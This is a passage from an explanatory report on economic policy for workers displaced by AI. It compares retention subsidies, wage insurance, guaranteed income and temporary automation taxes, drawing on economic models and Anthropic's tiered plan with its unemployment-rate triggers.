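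Much of that revenue would be tax that the government would otherwise collect in later years. If a company buys $100 million of equipment and pays 21 per cent tax on its profits, deducting the whole cost at once cuts its first-year tax by $21 million. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves it $4.2 million each year. With the slower deduction, the government collects $16.8 million more in the first year and $4.2 million less in each of the next four, so over five years it gains only the interest. The fund would receive extra revenue while companies built more data centres each year, but could run short if construction slowed.

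Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes two further taxes on data centres. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed taxing their operators' gross receipts, with helping people harmed by AI as a priority for the revenue. Representative Andrea Salinas wants to charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. She expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year, which would go to housing, public lands and infrastructure rather than to displaced workers.

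Senator Bernie Sanders's plan comes closest to a guaranteed income. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* describes a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and a public fund that would hold the shares and make annual payments to Americans. At a yield of 4 per cent, the fund would need $300 billion of shares to pay a million people $1,000 a month.

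Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution doubt that a special tax on AI would achieve much, according to Leddy. They would rather tax capital income more broadly, since most of the gains from AI are likely to go to capital. The Tax Foundation, a research group that favours neutral taxation, warns that the Warner and Wyden plans could drive data centres abroad, and prefers to tax the resulting profits. With a broad tax on capital, officials would also not have to decide which software counts as AI.

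### The main payments side by side

| Payment | Who misses out | Speed | What a dishonest claimant has to fake | If the worker changes employer | If the old work never returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention subsidy, including short-time work | New entrants, freelancers, carers | Fast where a scheme already exists | Lost hours or a threatened job | Stops | Usually delays the layoff |
| Hiring credit | Freelancers and people no employer wants | Starts when someone hires her | A new job | Stops, unless the next employer qualifies | Helps if other employers are hiring |
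| Wage insurance | New entrants, freelancers, people still looking for work | Starts with the new job | Her old or new pay | Can continue if the next job also pays less | Helps if other employers are hiring |
| Unemployment insurance | New entrants, most freelancers, carers | Days to weeks, depending on the agency | Being out of work | Stops when she starts a new job | Runs out, often within months |
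| Guaranteed income | Nobody, if it is universal | Fast once a payment list exists | Identity or residence, and income if it is means-tested | Continues | Continues while taxes can fund it |

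## Should governments slow job losses from automation, and for how long?

Subsidies and cash help people cope with automation, but a government could also slow automation, usually with a temporary tax, so that fewer people lose their jobs at once. Economists have mostly justified such a tax as giving up some output for the sake of fairness. Newer research suggests that the tax could also improve efficiency if displaced workers have trouble borrowing.

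### Why companies may automate too fast

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from two facts about displaced workers. They take a long time to change occupation, and they can't borrow much against the income they expect to earn afterwards. A claims clerk who retrains as a nurse may earn a good wage in three years, but few banks would lend her enough to live on until then.

Companies deciding whether to automate have no reason to consider that affected workers may be unable to borrow. Suppose a software project at an insurer lowers total income by $10,000 this year, mostly the clerks' income, and raises it by $11,000 next year. Shareholders who can borrow and lend at 5 per cent value next year's gain at about $10,500 today, so the insurer goes ahead. A clerk who is running out of savings and cannot borrow might value a dollar next year at only 80 cents today. Even if she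 received the whole gain, it would be worth only $8,800 to her today, less than the $10,000 loss, so she would prefer the insurer to wait. If she could also borrow at 5 per cent, she would agree with the shareholders.

Ganong and Noel found that spending drops sharply when unemployment benefits run out, which suggests that many displaced workers are in the clerk's position.

In the simple version of Beraja and Zorzi's model, a tax on automation, combined with measures that affect how many workers change occupation, makes displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off. The tax helps only while workers are still changing occupations. Once they have settled, they no longer need to borrow, so the tax should end.

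The researchers then fitted a more detailed version to the decline of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. In this version, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without a tax on automation investment, and in 22 years with the best tax. That tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to roughly 7 per cent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25.

In Beraja and Zorzi's model, slowing automation benefits workers in the automated occupations as much as a 0.80 per cent rise in consumption would. Other workers lose 0.19 per cent, and later generations lose 0.08 per cent because companies pay lower dividends. The overall gain of 0.20 per cent is small and seems to depend heavily on how the model is set up, since an earlier version of the paper (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) put it at 4 per cent. The gain was larger when they assumed that pay in the automated occupations fell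 behind faster than it really did, so a rapid AI shock might strengthen the case for slowing automation.

### How high the tax should be, and when it should fall

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, rely on fairness instead. The workers in their model are alike until a technology arrives that can do some of their jobs. Taxing the technology keeps its price up, which supports the pay of the people in those jobs while they look for a way out. Those workers' contribution to the best tax rate is

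(their total pay ÷ spending on the technology) × (extra value of a dollar to them) × (percentage fall in their pay when use of the technology rises by 1 per cent)

Suppose clerks' total pay is three times what employers spend on claims software, a dollar does 20 per cent more good for a clerk than for the average worker, and 1 per cent more software lowers clerks' pay by 0.1 per cent. The tax is then 3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 6 per cent. If half the clerks later leave and spending on software doubles, the tax falls to 1.5 per cent. The full formula adds a similar term for workers whose pay the technology raises.

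Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7 per cent of workers in routine jobs affected by automation moved to unaffected jobs each year after 1985. At that rate, half would still be in affected jobs after 26 years, or after about 15 if another 2 per cent retired each year.

For American routine jobs, the formula gives a tax of 7 to 16 per cent in the early years, depending on how well workers can borrow and share risks. If they can do both, the tax starts at 7 per cent and falls to 2.5 per cent by 2010. Without any tax, affected workers lose the equivalent of 1 to 3 per cent of their consumption, while other workers gain 8 per cent. The tax makes affected workers better off by 2 to 4 percentage points and the others worse off by 1 to 2. But protected workers may try less hard to leave these jobs. If they do, the tax has to fall faster, and in some cases it becomes a subsidy for automation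 by 2020.

A small tax on automation stops only the automation that was barely worth doing, and the government can hand out the revenue. Slowing the technology itself also delays the machines that save the most, and it raises no money. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that welfare would have been 0.42 per cent lower if the technology had advanced 50 per cent more slowly.

Both studies concern technologies that took decades to spread, and taxes of this size would hardly delay AI. The insurer in the earlier example replaces its clerk once AI costs less than $50,000 a year. With a 10 per cent tax, the pre-tax cost would have to fall to about $45,500, which would take just over two more months if AI gets 40 per cent cheaper each year. Delaying her replacement by a year would require a 67 per cent tax. Costs that don't fall, such as human checking, would lengthen the delay, but a government that wanted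 to give clerks several more years would probably need direct limits or a far higher tax than either study recommends.

### A tax code that favours machines

A government could remove tax incentives for automation before taxing it. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. About half of that decline came from more generous deductions for the cost of equipment.

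An employer may buy a machine that does a job no better than a person, just because capital is taxed less than labour. Acemoglu and colleagues put the best tax rates at about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital. Labour gets the lower rate because other problems in the job market already hold employment down. Moving to these rates would raise employment by 4 per cent.

If the government can't change the tax rates on labour and capital, a separate automation tax of about 10 per cent would raise employment by 1.1 per cent. Under that tax, employers would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than about 10 per cent. An insurer that would save 5 per cent by replacing a clerk would keep her, but the insurer in the earlier example, which would save 17 per cent with AI at $40,000, would still replace its clerk. A higher tax on all capital would be less precise, because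 it would also fall on machines that displace nobody, since they do work that people no longer do.

Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that cashiers replaced by self-checkout machines can do other productive things. The objection is good when employers are short of staff, but weaker when the cashiers would stay unemployed. The estimates also date from 2020, and tax law has changed since.

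Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, recommend equal marginal tax rates on hiring or training workers and on buying equipment or software. Beraja and Zorzi similarly argue that a government need not impose a net tax on automation. They suggest it could instead cut tax breaks for automation while workers adjust, as South Korea has done, or make companies pay severance or higher payroll taxes after they automate jobs.

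| Study | Problem with untaxed automation | Best tax on automation | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | About 5%, rising to 7% | About 25 years |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Displaced workers bear the losses | 7% to 16% at first | Falls as workers move to other jobs |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | The tax code favours machines | About 10% | As long as the tax code stays tilted |

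### When a wage subsidy can replace the tax

For an employer choosing between a worker who costs w and AI that costs c, a tax t on the AI has the same effect as a wage subsidy s when

t × c = s × w

Suppose an insurer can replace a clerk who costs it $60,000 with AI that costs $20,000. A 10 per cent tax on the AI would make replacing her $2,000 more expensive, and a subsidy of 3.3 per cent of her cost would make keeping her about $2,000 cheaper. The insurer would make the same choice in both cases, but the tax raises money whenever a company automates, while the subsidy costs the government money for every clerk who stays, including those whose jobs were safe.

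Lehr and Restrepo point out that a government that could identify the workers harmed by automation and direct wage subsidies or transfers to them would have no reason to tax the technology. American experience with such targeting is discouraging. They note that for each dollar of pay workers lost to import competition, Trade Adjustment Assistance payments rose by less than one cent.

A lower tax on all labour works like a permanent wage subsidy and doesn't require officials to identify the workers affected by automation. In calculations by Acemoglu and colleagues, a separate automation tax isn't justified once labour and capital are taxed at the right rates. A subsidy is also safer for companies with foreign competitors, because it lowers their costs, while an automation tax raises them.

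A retention subsidy has no effect on a company that never hired workers for the automated job. A new insurer that handles claims with AI from its first day, for example, has no claims clerks to retain. A tax on AI would affect its choice between AI and clerks, and a hiring credit might too if it were large enough.

Some taxes on the gains from automation don't slow it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which companies automate more than is good for everyone as a whole. In this model, neither a basic income nor a proportional tax on profits changes how much they automate. If replacing a clerk adds $10,000 to an insurer's profit, a 25 per cent tax leaves $7,500, so the insurer still replaces her. A charge on each unit of automation does change the decision. Although a proportional profits tax doesn't save jobs in this model, it may still be a sensible way to pay for cash transfers.

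### The case against slowing down

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, thinks governments should mostly take technology as given and help people adapt to it. In *Policies for the future of work should be based on its past* (2024), he argues that experts struggle to predict which innovations will replace workers and which will help them, and sometimes disagree even afterwards. A government that tries to redirect innovation is therefore likely to reduce it rather than improve it. This is a serious problem for a tax on AI, because the same language model may help an adjuster write letters in one office and replace clerks in another. Removing a general tax advantage for software avoids this problem.

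Slower automation also means lower output, and in both models of a temporary tax, other workers bear some of the cost. It can delay workers' moves to better jobs, as Italian short-time work seems to have done. Neither model's estimate for automation accounts for work moving abroad. If an American insurer pays a tax on AI and an overseas claims company doesn't, the insurer's claims clerk may lose her job to the overseas company instead. The government could tax AI wherever it handles American claims, but that would not help American companies that sell to foreign customers.

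Cheng and Schaal (2026), in *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, expect countries to diverge as some adopt AI faster than others. A country that taxed AI for 25 years while others did not would take a much bigger risk than one that withdrew a tax break for five years.

Furman would instead share the gains through taxes and transfers, which economists understand better than job programmes. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that to help workers in automated occupations as much as the best automation tax does, the government would have to give each of them $19,116 on average, or about $1.1 trillion in total. It could recover some of this from other workers, who would have borne part of the cost of slower automation under the tax, but would still be $923 billion short. Trade Adjustment Assistance, at its 2022 budget, comes to $27.6 billion on the same basis.

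So cash is an expensive substitute, at least in a model where the government can't solve the borrowing problem. A clerk would have less need for the insurer to wait if she could draw a larger benefit in her first two years, or take a public loan and repay it once she earns enough. The case for the tax weakens as such help improves.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, reach the same conclusion about steering technology in general, which is worth more when safety nets are less efficient. They add that as technology makes labour less valuable, the value of steering rises only up to a critical point, then falls, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. A likely reason is that a small change in technology can support a wage that is only slightly too high to compete, but supporting most people's wages against very cheap AI would mean giving up much of what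 AI can produce. A government would then do better to use the AI and share the income.

*Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, by Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, models what a majority of workers would vote for. In the model, if a partial basic income is available, workers do best by taxing capital more than labour in the long run to fund it.

### Moving from job support to income support

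If the best policy changes as the value of human work falls, a government needs a plan for changing its policy. Anthropic sets out three tiers of policy for the United States and uses the unemployment rate as the main signal for moving between them.

| Unemployment | Main support | Measures on the pace of job losses |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Wage insurance, retention credits, training grants, capital accounts | Voluntary steps by companies |
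| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for hard-hit industries, payments to people without benefits | Government rules and incentives |
| Above past peaks | Longer benefits that converge on a common floor, possibly a basic income or public AI fund | None named |

The capital accounts would give people a stake in the economy, perhaps including shares in AI companies. Anthropic wants to start them early because they grow slowly. An account that starts with $5,000 and grows by 5 per cent a year reaches about $13,300 after 20 years. That equals 13 weeks of the clerk's old wage, so the account could supplement other support but not replace it.

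Anthropic's warning that early measures could entrench the link between income and work is plausible. Employers will plan their staffing around retention credits, and voters may come to believe that people should have a job to get help. The company expects to phase out some early measures if conditions approach the third tier, but that tier includes more generous wage insurance, which pays only people who have found another job. Wage insurance could still help while some employers are hiring, but it does not loosen the link between income and work.

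The timing of the slowdown is harder to defend. Anthropic supports government action on the pace of displacement only at the second tier, but in both models of a temporary tax, much of the benefit comes early, while workers still have time to save and move. By the time unemployment reaches 10 per cent, many of the people whom a slower pace would have helped have already lost their jobs. However, nobody knows yet how large the AI shock will be, and slowing AI for a shock that never comes would reduce output needlessly. Anthropic wants the rules to apply to all companies, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to the rest. It also has a commercial interest in waiting, though it says it is willing to pay its fair share of tax.

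Ioana Marinescu's plan in *Resilient by Design* relies less on recognising each stage in time, because it would start two payments together. AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI a time-limited package of benefits, retraining and wage insurance. A Digital Dividend, funded by a tax on the digital sector, would give everyone a small cash payment. If jobs became scarce across the economy, the government could raise the dividend without first building a payment system or deciding who qualifies.

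Raising the dividend would be administratively simple but expensive. A payment of $50 a month to roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $160 billion a year. At $1,000 a month, it would cost $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of current federal revenue. The adjustment insurance still requires officials to decide which workers AI has displaced.

Cheng and Schaal likewise expect a move from job support to shared ownership of capital and free basic services. They expect the stages to overlap and some industries to reach the later ones long before others. If they are right, switching the whole country at once would be too late for some workers, such as translators, and too early for others, such as electricians.

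### Which statistics should trigger a change?

The unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. In a hypothetical labour force of 1,000 people, 950 have jobs and 50 are unemployed. Employers then stop replacing staff who retire, so 50 graduates don't get the jobs they would have had.

| What the 50 graduates do | Unemployed | Labour force | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
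| All keep looking | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Half stop looking | 75 | 975 | 7.7% |
| All stop looking | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |

Employment falls from 950 to 900 in every row. Yet under Anthropic's plan, the same loss would either trigger the second tier or barely raise the unemployment rate, depending on how soon the graduates stop looking for work. The unemployment rate would also leave out those who take part-time or much worse jobs. Anthropic recommends watching other signals, such as participation and wages, but sets no thresholds for them.

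A large loss of jobs in one part of the economy can also have little effect on the national unemployment rate. The Burning Glass Institute estimates a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, which is about 0.9 per cent of the American labour force. Even if all 1.5 million workers were looking for jobs, the unemployment rate would rise by less than one percentage point.

High unemployment can have causes unrelated to AI, as it did in the United States when the rate reached 10 per cent in October 2009 and nearly 15 per cent in April 2020. Longer unemployment benefits made sense both times, so a simple unemployment threshold works well for them. Rules that slow the use of AI would not have helped either time, so they need a second test, such as whether employment has fallen much more in occupations where companies have adopted AI than in others.

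The threshold for the third tier is also unclear. The highest unemployment rate in the monthly data, which begin in the 1940s, was in April 2020, but the rate in the Great Depression reached about 25 per cent. The difference between the two rates is equivalent to about 17 million people in today's labour force.

A better first trigger would be the share of people in work, measured separately for recent graduates and for those aged 25 to 54. This share falls when people lose their jobs, whether or not they keep looking for work, though it also falls when more people choose to study or care for children. Cheng and Schaal cite research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation come in the first year of a recession, so governments would have to act quickly when the share falls.

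Nobody can tell in the first year of job losses whether the jobs will return, so a government should wait longer than that before replacing job support with income support. It could wait to see whether employment stays low after the rest of the economy has recovered, and whether displaced workers still can't find jobs after a year or two of searching. Meanwhile, it could pay people cash without first determining whether their jobs will return.

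### How to end a measure on time

Colombia's opening to trade in 1990 shows why gradual plans are hard to keep. The government initially planned to lower tariffs on manufactured imports slowly from an average of 40 per cent, but it cut them to around 13 per cent within two years. According to Lehr and Restrepo, officials feared that companies would not restructure if the cuts were slow, and that a change in the political climate might stop the reform halfway.

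The researchers calculate that the country would have done better with a slower reform that still left a quarter of the original protection in place in 2000. The rapid cuts would have been right only if workers had left the protected industries at about 20 per cent a year, instead of the estimated 3 per cent. Yet the officials' fears were reasonable, and they apply equally to a subsidy for clerks. An insurer that expects the government to extend the subsidy, as Germany extended short-time work in 2012, has little reason to find its clerks other work.

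Governments also end good programmes too early. Trade Adjustment Assistance lapsed even though its wage insurance appears to have saved public money. An end date in law makes it easier to stop a subsidy that has failed, but it also lets a useful one expire when legislators are busy or divided. A government that comes to rely on revenue from an automation tax, however, may keep the tax after displaced workers no longer need help.

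A government can weaken the pressure for extensions by giving each worker her own time limit. If a clerk's subsidy lasts three years from the day software takes over her work, subsidies run out for a few people each month rather than for everyone on one date, when every employer and union would demand more time. The government could also exclude people who newly train as clerks, so that the scheme doesn't attract them into a shrinking occupation.

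A government could also let the clerk take part of her remaining subsidy as cash when she leaves. Suppose her employer is due another $10,000 over the next year. If she could take $5,000 of it when she resigned, she could afford to start a nursing course, and the government would save the other $5,000. The government would also end up paying some clerks who were about to leave anyway, but the subsidy would no longer hold people in jobs with no future.
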